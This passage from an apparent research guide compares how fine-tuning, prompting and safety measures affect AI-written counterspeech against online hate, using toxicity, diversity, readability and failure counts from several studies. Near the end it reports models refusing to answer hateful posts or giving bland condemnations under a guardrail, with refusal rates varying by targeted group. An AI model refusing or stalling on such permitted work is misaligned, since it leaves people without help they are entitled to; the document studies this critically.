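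Cima and colleagues also repeated the 36 configurations with Qwen3-8B, a newer and smaller model from Alibaba that is better at following instructions. All seven scores differed significantly between the two models, with Qwen3-8B better on some and worse on others. LLaMA2-13B's replies were noticeably easier to read. Qwen3-8B's configurations tended to have more similar scores, which suggests that the choice of training data and prompt affected it less.

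A newer model is therefore not necessarily better at this task, and the toxicity score of 0.119 describes LLaMA2-13B rather than Multi-target CONAN. The significance tests compare the two models, but they don't establish whether each corpus changed Qwen3-8B's scores in the same direction as LLaMA2-13B's. A team choosing training data would most want to know this.

### Rule out dominated configurations

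A team may find no configuration that is best on all four scores, but it can still rule some out. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The team has no reason to choose a dominated configuration, however it weighs the four scores, as long as they cover everything that matters.

In the table of five configurations, the model trained on Multi-target CONAN scores better on all four measures than the one trained on the intervention data. It has higher relevance (0.129 against 0.083), diversity (0.754 against 0.545) and readability (0.805 against 0.753), and lower toxicity (0.119 against 0.142).

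Each of the other four configurations beats each of the rest on at least one score. The model with Reddit conversations has the highest relevance, diversity and readability, and the untuned model with earlier messages has the lowest toxicity. The model trained on Multi-target CONAN alone isn't the best on any score, but it is less toxic than the version with Reddit conversations and beats both untuned configurations on the other three scores. A team that wants a compromise might well choose it.

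Adding earlier messages to the untuned model's prompt improves its relevance, diversity and toxicity scores but lowers readability by 0.002, so the plain version narrowly avoids being worse on all four measures. The drop in readability is a fifth of a point on the Flesch scale, and roughly 20 extra syllables across all 128 replies would account for it.

Of the 36 configurations, 17 are dominated, including all six trained only on the intervention data and none of the six that use the untuned model. The model trained on Multi-target CONAN is dominated once the comparison includes the other prompts. With earlier messages and the author's posts in its prompt, the same model scores better on all four measures, with 0.135 for relevance, 0.836 for diversity, 0.851 for readability and 0.090 for toxicity. This improvement needs no further training, but it requires collecting the author's other posts.

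Not being dominated is only weak evidence that a configuration is good. The most toxic configuration, which was trained on all three corpora and prompted with only the toxic comment, is also not dominated, because its diversity is 0.001 higher than that of a configuration that is otherwise better. That other configuration has a diversity of 0.850 rather than 0.851, but it is far more relevant, easier to read and less than half as toxic.

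Differences this small mean very little with only one reply per comment, so it makes sense to treat them as ties. Even a tolerance of 0.002 would rule out the untuned model and the most toxic configuration.

Dominance does have an advantage over the combined ranking that Cima and colleagues used to choose configurations for human evaluation. A model scores higher in that ranking for writing differently from the plain untuned model, whether or not the change is an improvement, because one of the seven measures, adaptation, is the difference between their replies. Every fine-tuned configuration scored above 0.85 on adaptation, while the untuned model with earlier messages scored 0.490. That configuration ranked last among those that adapt to the forum or conversation but not to the author, although it had the lowest toxicity of all 36 and crowd workers later rated it among the best.

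### Set a ceiling on toxicity

To choose among the remaining configurations, a team has to decide how much of one score it would give up for another. It can set a limit on toxicity, discard every configuration above that limit and pick the best of the rest on the score that matters most. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* describes this as the ε-constraint method, where ε is the limit. This is often easier than weighting the scores and adding them up, because nobody knows how many points of readability a point of toxicity is worth.

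Suppose a charity mainly wants relevant replies. If it set no limit on toxicity, it would choose the model fine-tuned with Reddit conversations from among the five configurations in the first table. If it capped average toxicity at 0.10, only the two untuned configurations would remain, and it would choose the one with earlier messages in its prompt. Judging by these five rows, fine-tuning is too risky.

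All 36 configurations together lead to a different conclusion. Nine stay below the ceiling, and four of those use a fine-tuned model. This table shows the best configuration for each aim, with its toxicity in brackets.

| Aim | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.207 (0.177): Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations, with earlier messages | 0.141 (0.063): untuned, with earlier messages and the author's posts |
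| Diversity | 0.876 (0.233): all three corpora, with earlier messages | 0.836 (0.090): Multi-target CONAN, with earlier messages and the author's posts |
| Readability | 0.924 (0.137): Multi-target CONAN and intervention data, with earlier messages and the author's posts | 0.906 (0.098): all three corpora, with the author's posts |

The ceiling lowers the highest available relevance score by about a third, but the highest diversity score by only 5% and the highest readability score by only 2%. An organisation that posts many replies and doesn't want them to sound alike could therefore use a model trained on Multi-target CONAN, provided it also gives the model context. On these scores, an organisation that cares most about relevance has no reason to fine-tune.

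The choice depends on the ceiling. A ceiling of 0.08 leaves only four configurations, all untuned, while 0.15 leaves 21 and raises the highest available relevance to 0.173. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* warns that it can be difficult to choose a suitable limit without knowing which combinations are possible, so it makes sense to try several and see how each affects the other scores.

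A ceiling should also be set for a particular classifier, because switching to another could even change the order of the configurations. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored the toxicity results of 37 language models with a later version of Perspective and got a different ranking. One configuration here misses the ceiling by 0.001, and two others pass by less than 0.01. A team that switches classifiers should set a new ceiling before choosing a configuration.

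## Check whether the pattern holds elsewhere

Cima and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes replies more varied but also more toxic, but their evidence comes mainly from one model with 13 billion parameters. Studies of other models show the same two changes when the untuned model is polite, whereas fine-tuning makes a model far less toxic if it tended to agree with hateful posts beforehand. One team got more varied but ruder replies just by changing the prompt, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible cause.

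### Six small models

Muhammad and colleagues tested six models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Each model answered posts from the merged CONAN data in four ways:

- zero-shot, with only an instruction to write a brief, factual and respectful reply
- one-shot, with one randomly chosen counterspeech pair added to the prompt
- few-shot, with 20 pairs added to the prompt
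- after fine-tuning with LoRA

This table leaves out the one-shot results, which mostly fall between the zero-shot and few-shot ones.

| Model | Diversity, zero-shot | Diversity, few-shot | Diversity, fine-tuned | Toxicity, zero-shot | Toxicity, few-shot | Toxicity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
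| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SmolLM 360M | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.651 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.098 |

On average, fine-tuning raised diversity by 15% and more than doubled toxicity. Few-shot prompting achieved the same diversity with a smaller rise in toxicity.

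The averages understate how well few-shot prompting worked for the Gemma and Llama models. It raised their average diversity from 0.56 to 0.75 and their toxicity from 0.01 to 0.04. Fine-tuning brought them to about the same diversity, but with a toxicity of 0.09. For Gemma 2B and Llama 3B, few-shot prompting matched or beat fine-tuning on diversity, toxicity, BERTScore, BLEURT and novelty, to two decimal places. Few-shot prompting produced more toxic output than fine-tuning only for the two smallest models tested.

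After fine-tuning, all six models had almost the same scores, although they had started far apart, as one would expect if they all learned to imitate the same replies. How a model's scores changed therefore depended on where they started. For example, Llama 1B's diversity rose from 0.52 to 0.74, while SmolLM 135M's fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

The fine-tuned models' toxicity is still low on a scale from 0 to 1. Muhammad and colleagues publish only averages, so it is unclear whether a few replies became very rude or many became slightly ruder. They read some of the fine-tuned replies and found a few that could seem hostile or confrontational. They trained the models for only one epoch and then stored the weights at lower precision, so more careful training might have given better results.

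### Refusals and gibberish

Some of the diversity gain in the Llama models may come from fewer refusals. Llama 1B refused to answer 10.1% of the posts and Llama 3B 4.5%, while none of the other models refused more than 0.05%. These rates combine all four methods, so they don't show whether examples or fine-tuning made refusals rarer.

Refusals are unlikely to explain all of the Llama models' low zero-shot diversity, because Llama 3B refused less than half as often as Llama 1B but its replies were slightly less varied. Only the Llama models' prompts put the words "Debunk the claim" before each post, which may also have encouraged replies of the same form.

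Removing the refusals moved Llama 1B from third to first place in the overall ranking of six models. A team that plans to discard refusals and ask again should rank models with refusals removed. If the model has to answer every post on the first attempt, refusals should count as failures.

Larger models refused less often in *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R7B to answer 2,000 abusive tweets and all the posts in Multi-target CONAN. An automated search for stock refusal phrases found them only in Command R7B's replies to the tweets, and in at most 0.9% of those. But Command R7B sometimes replied as if it were the person under attack, which is also useless as counterspeech and wouldn't be counted in a refusal rate.

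In the study by Muhammad and colleagues, gibberish inflates the diversity scores of the two smallest models, so the slight drop in SmolLM 135M's score after fine-tuning may be an improvement.

### How the weighting decides the winner

Muhammad and colleagues ranked the methods by their composite of five rescaled scores. The published values fit this formula, applied to the 24 combinations of model and method:

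rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For toxicity, the scale runs the other way, so that the least toxic combination gets 1.

| Method | BERTScore | Novelty | Composite of all five scores | Composite without BERTScore and BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.531 | 0.808 | 3.293 | 1.974 |
| Zero-shot | 0.519 | 0.825 | 3.036 | 2.079 |
| Few-shot | 0.520 | 0.804 | 2.894 | 1.891 |
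| Fine-tuned | 0.526 | 0.780 | 2.512 | 1.338 |

Rescaling gives small differences a lot of influence when all the results are close together. BERTScore varies by only about 0.05 across the 24 combinations, while diversity varies by 0.27. After rescaling, each range counts for one full point.

Rescaling the scores changes which combination ranks first. With rescaled scores, Llama 3B with one example is first (4.275) and Gemma 2B with 20 examples is third (4.056). Adding the original scores and subtracting toxicity puts Gemma first, with 2.44 to Llama's 2.39. The main reason is that, after rescaling, Llama's lead of about 0.02 in BERTScore adds more to the total than Gemma's lead of 0.08 in diversity.

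One-shot prompting still ranked first when Muhammad and colleagues changed the weights to favour quality, safety or creativity. But without BERTScore and BLEURT, zero-shot prompting ranks first because of its high novelty. If diversity also counts double, few-shot prompting ranks first with 2.76, ahead of one-shot with 2.68 and zero-shot with 2.59.

Few-shot prompting does at least as well as fine-tuning on diversity, toxicity and novelty, so no weighting of the three puts fine-tuning ahead. Fine-tuning scores slightly higher than few-shot prompting on BERTScore and BLEURT, but one-shot prompting scores higher still on both, even though the random split of the data probably favoured the fine-tuned models.

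The composite includes neither readability nor word overlap with the post. A team that cares about either could reasonably arrive at another ranking.

### More variety from prompts alone

If human-written examples cause the trade-off, it should also appear when they are only in the prompt. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, tested this with 853 offensive Twitter comments on news articles and the replies that other users had posted. They did no fine-tuning. These are their results for GPT-3.5:

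| Prompt | Diversity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.658 | 0.057 |
| Comment and a named strategy | 0.672 | 0.070 |
| The same, with 3 examples | 0.782 | 0.088 |
| The same, with 5 examples | 0.791 | 0.081 |
| The same, with 10 examples | 0.778 | 0.090 |

Nearly all of the extra variety came from the first three examples. Naming a strategy added little variety but accounted for about half of the rise in toxicity between the first prompt and the one with five examples. One of the nine strategies was hostile language, so some prompts asked for a rude reply.

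When given a named strategy and examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini also produced more varied and slightly more toxic counterspeech. Llama 3 8B's counterspeech became more toxic but less varied.

Giving GPT-3.5 five examples made its replies more varied, but it also lowered a classifier's average confidence that they were counterspeech from 0.87 to 0.53. Replies by Twitter users had a diversity of 0.90 and a toxicity of 0.13, so the examples moved the model part of the way towards how people argue on Twitter.

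Adding the article's headline to the prompt instead of a strategy and examples raised GPT-4's diversity from 0.624 to 0.678. This gain was smaller than the one from examples, but toxicity stayed at 0.039.

### The type of reply matters

The CrowdCounter experiments show a similar link between variety and toxicity across types of reply. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the dataset and asked each for six types of reply. The results for two of the models were:

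| Type of reply | Diversity, Llama 3 | Toxicity, Llama 3 | Diversity, DialoGPT | Toxicity, DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Empathy | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Shaming | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Contradiction | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Humour | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Question | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Warnings are the least toxic type of counterspeech but also the most similar to one another. Questions are the most toxic, perhaps because they often repeat the claim they question, which a classifier can mistake for hate.

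Compared with replies from models trained without types, asking for a type of counterspeech raised toxicity in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and type, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in two. Toxicity fell for warnings in all four models. Saha and colleagues' conclusion that asking for a type increases toxicity is therefore too general.

They also conclude that asking for a type makes replies more relevant, because BLEURT rose in 21 of the 24 combinations. But they compared each reply with a human reply of the requested type, so naming the type gave the model a hint about the human reply. The higher scores therefore don't show that the model addressed the post any better.

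More varied training data doesn't necessarily make a model's output more toxic. Saha and colleagues also trained the four models, without types, separately on about 2,000 pairs from each of CrowdCounter, the Gab intervention data and the Reddit intervention data. Average diversity was 0.81 for the models trained on CrowdCounter, 0.66 for Gab and 0.64 for Reddit. Average toxicity was 0.17 for CrowdCounter and Gab, and 0.20 for Reddit. Each model answered posts from the same source as its training data, so differences between the posts may have affected the scores.

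The Reddit replies had the lowest toxicity of the three datasets, but the models trained on them were the most toxic. Cima and colleagues got the same result with a different model and classifier, so it probably isn't a fluke.

### When the untuned model agrees with the hate

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on toxicity in Weisz's *Automating Counterspeech in Dialogue Systems* (2022). Weisz trained DialoGPT on Multi-target CONAN and kept the test posts out of the training set. Toxicity fell from 60.1% to 12.9%, close to the 9.3% for the human replies.

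The untuned model had learned from Reddit conversations and often agreed with the hateful post, in replies such as "You're absolutely right". Weisz's toxicity score combines a standard classifier with rules that detect agreement with hate, so these replies counted as toxic even when they were polite.

The decoding settings also made the untuned model look worse. Weisz used beam search and required at least 20 tokens, and toxicity jumped once the minimum was long enough to fit the stock sentence "I don't know why you're being downvoted". In *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, Saha and colleagues tested the same version of DialoGPT on posts from the same dataset. They used random sampling and a classifier without rules for agreement, and the model's average toxicity was only 0.19.

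Weisz's fine-tuned model did not become clearly more varied. The share of different two-word sequences fell from 24.4% to 22.3%, compared with 56.8% for the human replies, while an entropy measure rose slightly. Weisz attributes much of the repetition to beam search. One recurring phrase was "They are our brothers and sisters", which Tekiroğlu and colleagues had also noticed in their models' replies.

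Weisz found that a model trained first on the Gab data and then on Multi-target CONAN began almost 15% of its replies in ordinary conversation with "I don't think it's fair to", a side effect that tests on hateful posts would miss. It also generated an objection to a comment that a football match had provided the best drama of the World Cup so far. This would matter for a general chatbot, but hardly matters for a program that only drafts counterspeech.

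The effect of model size also depends on the set-up. Saha and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the hateful post, without instructions. On Multi-target CONAN, the toxicity of its output rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.19 for the largest. Muhammad and colleagues used a prompt that asked for respect, and the average toxicity of the SmolLM models' output fell from 0.114 to 0.068 as size increased. Larger models may be better both at continuing a hateful text and at following an instruction to be polite, but neither study tested this explanation. The toxicity of a third family of models, Flan-T5, showed no consistent trend with size.

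### Long replies for educated readers

Prompted chatbots tend to write long replies that are hard to read. ChatGPT's replies had Flesch Reading Ease scores between 29 and 32 on all four datasets that Saha and colleagues used. Ngueajio and colleagues report that the human replies in Multi-target CONAN score 59.6, about a US ninth-grade reading level, while the replies from their three models mostly required a college education.

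Their models also wrote between 52 and 122 words per reply to the Multi-target CONAN posts, compared with 25 for the human replies. The two prompts that asked for a concise reply produced longer replies than the one that didn't. In the study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4's replies averaged 46 words and the human ones 19.

Ngueajio and colleagues describe readability as falling when replies get longer, but their comparison of prompts showed the opposite. A prompt that asked the model to write as a compassionate NGO worker produced the longest replies and also the most readable ones. Simply asking for fewer words may therefore not make the replies easier to read.

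The compassionate prompt also reduced the share of replies that a classifier labelled hateful, for all three models on both datasets. On Multi-target CONAN, Command R7B's share fell from 5.6% to 2.2%. Replies can therefore become both more readable and less toxic, at least when the team accepts longer ones.

Imitation alone can't easily explain how much fine-tuning improved readability in the 36-configuration experiment. The model trained on Multi-target CONAN scored 80.5 there, about 20 points higher than the human replies in that dataset. The two teams' programs may count syllables or sentences differently, but the model may also have learned to write more simply than its examples.

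### Which effects recur

The most consistent result is that human-written examples make a polite, instruction-following model more varied and more toxic. Cima et al., Muhammad et al. and Lin et al. all found this, each with a different toxicity classifier, so it isn't specific to Perspective. The data seems to matter more than whether the examples are in the training set or the prompt. ParsCN fits this explanation, since the replies that Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity took mostly from Multi-target CONAN were more toxic than those their models generated.

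Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers toxicity depends on how toxic the model's output was beforehand. Current chatbots already produce little toxic text, so training one on these datasets will probably raise its toxicity. Weisz's large reduction is relevant mainly to models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

The changes in relevance and readability have much less support. None of the other studies measured the readability of the same model's replies before and after fine-tuning, or how many words those replies shared with the posts. Some measured similarity to a human reply instead, which is weak evidence of relevance to the post. The average BERTScore rose from 5.9% to 14.2% after fine-tuning in Weisz's study, but only from 0.519 to 0.526, on a different scale, in the study by Muhammad and colleagues.

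Neither prompting nor fine-tuning is better in general. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier research, although it notes that prompted large models have outperformed smaller fine-tuned ones in some tests. A team considering fine-tuning should first put some of its training pairs in the prompt and score the replies. Comparing fine-tuning only with a zero-shot prompt could make it look necessary when a few examples in the prompt would be enough.

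## Find out why a score got worse

A rise in average toxicity doesn't tell a team what went wrong with the replies or which part of the training to change. A diagnosis takes three steps:

1. Label each configuration's failed replies by type and count them.
2. Compare the length and style of the replies with those of the untuned model and the training data.
3. Change one factor at a time, such as a training corpus or part of the prompt, and count again.

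Cima and colleagues did this kind of analysis after crowd workers rated all four fine-tuned configurations they were shown below the untuned model. The fine-tuned models had written some abusive replies, but far more often they had written harmless ones that no longer looked like interventions.

### Count the failures

Cima and colleagues used the labels "toxic", "degenerate" and "unframed", and a reply can have more than one. As before, a toxic reply scores above 0.5 on Perspective, and a degenerate one is too short (under ten tokens), incomplete or partly copied from the post. A reply is unframed if nothing marks it as an intervention, meaning it doesn't tell the post's author what to do, appeal to a norm or open with an imperative.

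| Configuration | Toxic | Degenerate | Unframed | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
| Untuned, with earlier messages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| Untuned, with earlier messages and the author's posts | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations | 13.3% | 26.6% | 80.5% | 19 |
| Intervention data, with the author's posts | 5.5% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 12 |
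| Multi-target CONAN and intervention data, with the author's posts | 3.1% | 19.5% | 65.6% | 14 |
| Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations, with earlier messages and the author's posts | 8.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% | 17 |

The configuration in the last row had the best combined automatic scores among those that adapt to both the conversation and the author, but only 12 of its 128 replies had any marker of an intervention. One comment made fun of "red tide" as a political slogan because a real red tide kills fish. The model's reply was normal for Reddit but didn't challenge anything: "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

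The three labels don't cover false statements, such as one model's claim that Elon Musk had never said he would reinstate Donald Trump. They also flag some replies that haven't failed. "Most immigrants have jobs and pay tax" is a reasonable answer to the invented post, but it would probably count as degenerate because it is so short. A model that averages 12 tokens per reply will often fall below the ten-token limit even when its replies make sense. A sample of the replies under each label is therefore worth reading before trusting the counts.

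### When an unframed reply is good counterspeech

The unframed label needs particular care because it covers some recognised forms of counterspeech. Of the three example replies to the post about lazy immigrants, only the denouncing one is framed, because it opens with "Please don't post things like this". The factual and empathetic replies are unframed, although NGO staff write many like them.

Cima and colleagues told the model to act as a moderator, so a reply without that framing doesn't follow part of the instructions. But their conclusion that 80–90% of some models' replies "do not function as counterspeech" is too strong, because many of these replies could be acceptable to a charity that wants factual rebuttals.

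The rule can also miss a gentle appeal to a norm. It labels one reply as unframed, although the reply begins by saying it's important to remember that "people can have different opinions and still get along". The same team had presented this reply as an example of effective counterspeech in *Contextualized Counterspeech*.

Cima and colleagues checked that the label wasn't just a measure of length. Among fine-tuned models' replies of at least 30 tokens, 82% were still unframed. Crowd workers also rated unframed replies as less suitable counterspeech. However, the untuned model never wrote an unframed reply, so comparing framed and unframed replies is partly a comparison of untuned and fine-tuned models. Within a single configuration, stylistic features such as imperatives had little relationship with the ratings.

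### Compare length and style

Linguists call the kind of language that suits a situation its register. A moderator's register is explicit about rules and tells people what to do, while people chatting on a forum mostly react. Averages over all the configurations show a large shift from the moderator's register to the forum register.

| | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 72.8 | 16.8 |
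| Sentences per reply | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Replies that appeal to a norm | 96% | 20% |
| Average similarity between replies | 0.383 | 0.207 |

The training data is consistent with this. Human replies in Multi-target CONAN average about 25 words. Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) limited crowd workers to 140 characters when collecting the intervention data for *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, and the replies to Reddit conversations average 18 tokens. The model trained on this data wrote even shorter replies, at 12 tokens, when its prompt included the author's posts. Imitation explains why the replies became shorter but doesn't account for their being shorter than the examples.

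Other kinds of fine-tuning on short answers have a similar effect. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three instruction-following models on factual questions with answers of about 30 tokens. Before training, the models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. Afterwards, one model answered a request for a letter in a single sentence and ignored an instruction to use only lowercase. Across 60 fine-tuned versions, those whose answers shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy on an instruction-following test (a rank correlation of 0.77). A counterspeech model that stops responding as a moderator may have the same problem.

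The shift in register improves two of the automatic scores. Average readability rose by about 26 points on the Flesch scale. Shorter sentences account for only about one of those points, since the untuned model averages about 13 tokens per sentence and the fine-tuned ones about 12. The rest must come from shorter words, with about three fewer syllables in every ten words. Leaving out the untuned model's typical phrases, such as "constructive dialogue" and "inclusive community", makes a reply easier to read.

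Diversity rises for a similar reason. Moderators repeat themselves because they enforce the same rules in every conversation, and 90% of the untuned model's replies contained at least one stock moderation phrase. Removing these phrases makes replies less alike, even if the model adds no new arguments. A configuration can therefore score higher on readability and diversity by dropping the sentences that made its replies interventions.

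A toxicity filter doesn't solve this problem. Of the 128 replies from the configuration in the last row of the first table, 11 were toxic and 116 were unframed. A filter would remove the 11 toxic replies. Even if all 11 were also unframed, 105 of the remaining 117 replies, or 90%, would still be unframed.

### Change one factor at a time

Comparing configurations that differ in only one corpus helps show which corpus causes which failure. The prompt contained only the toxic comment in the first two rows of this table, but also included the commenter's other posts in the third.

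| Change | Toxic replies | Unframed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the untuned model on Multi-target CONAN | 0% → 0.8% | 0% → 82.8% |
| Add Reddit conversations to Multi-target CONAN | 0.8% → 13.3% | 82.8% → 80.5% |
| Add Multi-target CONAN to the intervention data | 5.5% → 3.1% | 35.9% → 65.6% |

Fine-tuning on Multi-target CONAN removes the framing and adds hardly any toxic replies, while fine-tuning on the Reddit conversations keeps the framing and adds many. Cima and colleagues used comparisons like these, and regressions on all the replies, to test three explanations for the failures.

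**Instruction overload.** *Contextualized Counterspeech* suggested that the model couldn't handle so much information at once, and that larger models would do better. If so, an untuned model should also fail when given the same long prompt. Cima and colleagues gave an untuned model and one trained on Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations the same toxic comments, earlier messages and posts by each comment's author. The trained model wrote unframed replies to 116 of the 128 comments, and the untuned model wrote none.

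This is strong evidence against overload as the main cause. The fine-tuned models may have started from a different version of LLaMA 2, but that version also follows instructions, so the difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Oddly, Cima and colleagues still mention overload as a possible cause in their closing discussion.

A long prompt may still make replies worse. For the model trained on Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations, adding the earlier messages and the author's posts raised the share of unframed replies by 10 percentage points and the share of degenerate replies by 14. More than half of the untuned model's replies also broke off when the prompt included a summary of the author. Cima and colleagues left those configurations out of their detailed analysis because crowd workers had not rated them.

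**Toxic priming.** Another possibility is that the model learns hostility from Reddit and then imitates the hostile author whose posts are in its input. A regression on all the replies supports the first part of this explanation, since training on Reddit conversations multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. That would raise a toxic share of 2% to about 9%.

Models trained on Reddit conversations wrote toxic replies less often when they were given the author's posts (7.6%) than when they weren't (9.9%). In the regression, Reddit training multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7 without the posts and by about 2.1 with them. The hostility seems to come from the training corpus, in which nearly a fifth of the texts are toxic, rather than from the person the model is answering. A team that wants fewer toxic replies should therefore check the training data before removing context from the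 prompt.

The **register shift** explanation is that the models learned to write the kind of text they were trained on, which didn't include moderation. Training on Multi-target CONAN, which rarely addresses a post's author, multiplied the odds of an unframed reply by 7.3, compared with 2.1 for the Reddit conversations. The intervention data, which is the closest to moderation, had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.9).

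Only models trained on Reddit conversations moved closer to the style of the toxic comments. On a measure combining many grammatical features, their average distance from those comments was 25.4, compared with 29.0 for the untuned configurations and 28.8 for the other fine-tuned ones.

The evidence supports register shift better than the other two explanations, but the odds ratios don't hold for every configuration. The model trained only on the intervention data left 35.9% of its replies unframed when it had the author's posts, while the untuned model left none unframed. The odds ratio of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that training on this data preserves the framing. Adding Reddit conversations slightly lowered the unframed share in the table above, so the odds ratio of 2.1 must come from configurations with other prompts.

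Cima and colleagues don't explain why their failure analysis covers 6,912 replies when the experiment produced 4,608. The larger number would mean 54 configurations instead of 36. They probably counted prompts with one and two earlier messages separately, which would give each of the six models nine prompts instead of six, for a total of 54. This fits their description of the data, where they mention up to two earlier messages in one place and only the most recent one in another.

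If that is right, two-thirds of the replies in the regressions had earlier messages in the prompt, instead of half. The pooled results would then depend more on those prompts, but the rates for individual configurations wouldn't change, because each uses 128 replies. Either way, all the replies answer the same 128 comments, so they provide less evidence than 6,912 independent replies would.

### When clean training data makes a model ruder

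Reddit training can't be the only cause of the toxicity, although Cima and colleagues conclude that it is. In the first table, the two configurations trained on intervention data but not on Reddit conversations wrote seven and four toxic replies, while the untuned model wrote none. Reddit training also can't explain why the intervention data, the least toxic of the three corpora, raised average toxicity.

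Part of the answer is how toxicity is spread across the replies. When its prompt included the author's posts, the model trained on the intervention data had almost the same average toxicity as the one trained on Multi-target CONAN and Reddit conversations, but less than half as many replies above 0.5. Training on the intervention data seems to lead to many mildly toxic replies, while training on the Reddit conversations seems to lead to more extreme ones. The toxic shares of the corpora count only texts above 0.5, so they would not include mildly toxic training replies.

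The way the crowd workers wrote their replies may explain the mild toxicity. Qian and colleagues found that one of their most common strategies was to name the offensive word and urge the author to stop using it. Another was to call the post racist, sexist or homophobic. Gligorić and colleagues showed that a classifier can mislabel such replies as abuse. To test this, a team could replace the words that a reply repeats from the post with neutral ones and score it again. If toxicity falls sharply, it came mostly from the quoted words; otherwise, the model's own wording has probably become ruder.

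Fine-tuning may also weaken the training that made a model polite, whatever the new data contains. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to train six small instruction-following models on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Dolly isn't meant to contain toxic text. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and counted the toxic outputs.

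| Model | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Gemma 2 2B also became more toxic when Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned it on counterspeech, and some of that rise might have happened with any training data. But Llama 2, the one exception in the table, belongs to the same family as the model Cima and colleagues used. Weakened safety training is therefore a less convincing explanation for Cima and colleagues' results than for Muhammad and colleagues'.

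A control run can help separate the two causes. The team fine-tunes the same model on an equal number of neutral question-and-answer pairs, with answers about as long as the counterspeech, and has it reply to the same posts. If toxicity rises by as much as it did after counterspeech training, replacing the counterspeech data is unlikely to help.

### Safety training and bland arguments

Safety training can also make counterspeech worse by making a model so cautious that it refuses to respond or avoids the argument. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, tested this with 227 hateful messages from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They used an early version of Mistral 7B because it seemed to have no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 57% of dangerous or offensive test requests, compared with 18% for the next version.

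The model answered each message in up to two sentences, with or without a guardrail, a short system prompt with instructions to be respectful, avoid harmful or negative content and promote fairness. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of 235 replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Replies with the guardrail averaged 3.04 for cogency (the number and soundness of their supporting arguments), compared with 3.38 for replies without it. The two sets were about equally polite and scored almost the same on an automatic safety check.

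One message claimed that no amount of aid would civilise Black people. With the guardrail, the model's reply only called the claim harmful and said that society should strive to be more just. Without it, the reply gave bystanders a reason to reject the claim, namely that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation, not on physical abilities.

The guardrail lowered cogency most when the prompt didn't specify what to argue against, with a score of 2.78 compared with 3.53 without the guardrail. When the prompt pointed to a particular part of the message, such as its weakest claim or underlying stereotype, the gap was only about 0.2. The guardrail seems to make a model more likely to condemn a message in general terms when it has no specific claim to answer.

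This experiment tested an instruction in the prompt, not safety training, and only on one small model. Bonaldi and colleagues suspect that safety training causes the same problem, but they didn't compare versions of a model trained with and without it. They don't recommend removing guardrails altogether.

Later results make it less likely that more cautious models simply produce weaker arguments. In the study by Muhammad and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B had the second-highest refusal rate, but people rated 81% of its sampled replies as both relevant and specific, the highest share of the six models. Gemma 2 2B hardly ever refused, but 47% of its sampled replies received that rating.

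The wording of a post often seems to trigger refusals. Ngueajio and colleagues found that Command R7B was especially sensitive to explicit insults against women. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on a related task, rewriting offensive texts politely. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset, and were highest for HateXplain, which names social groups much more often than the other two datasets. Teams should therefore count refusals separately for each target group, because a model that answers nearly every post about one group may refuse many about another.

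## Repair one score without losing another

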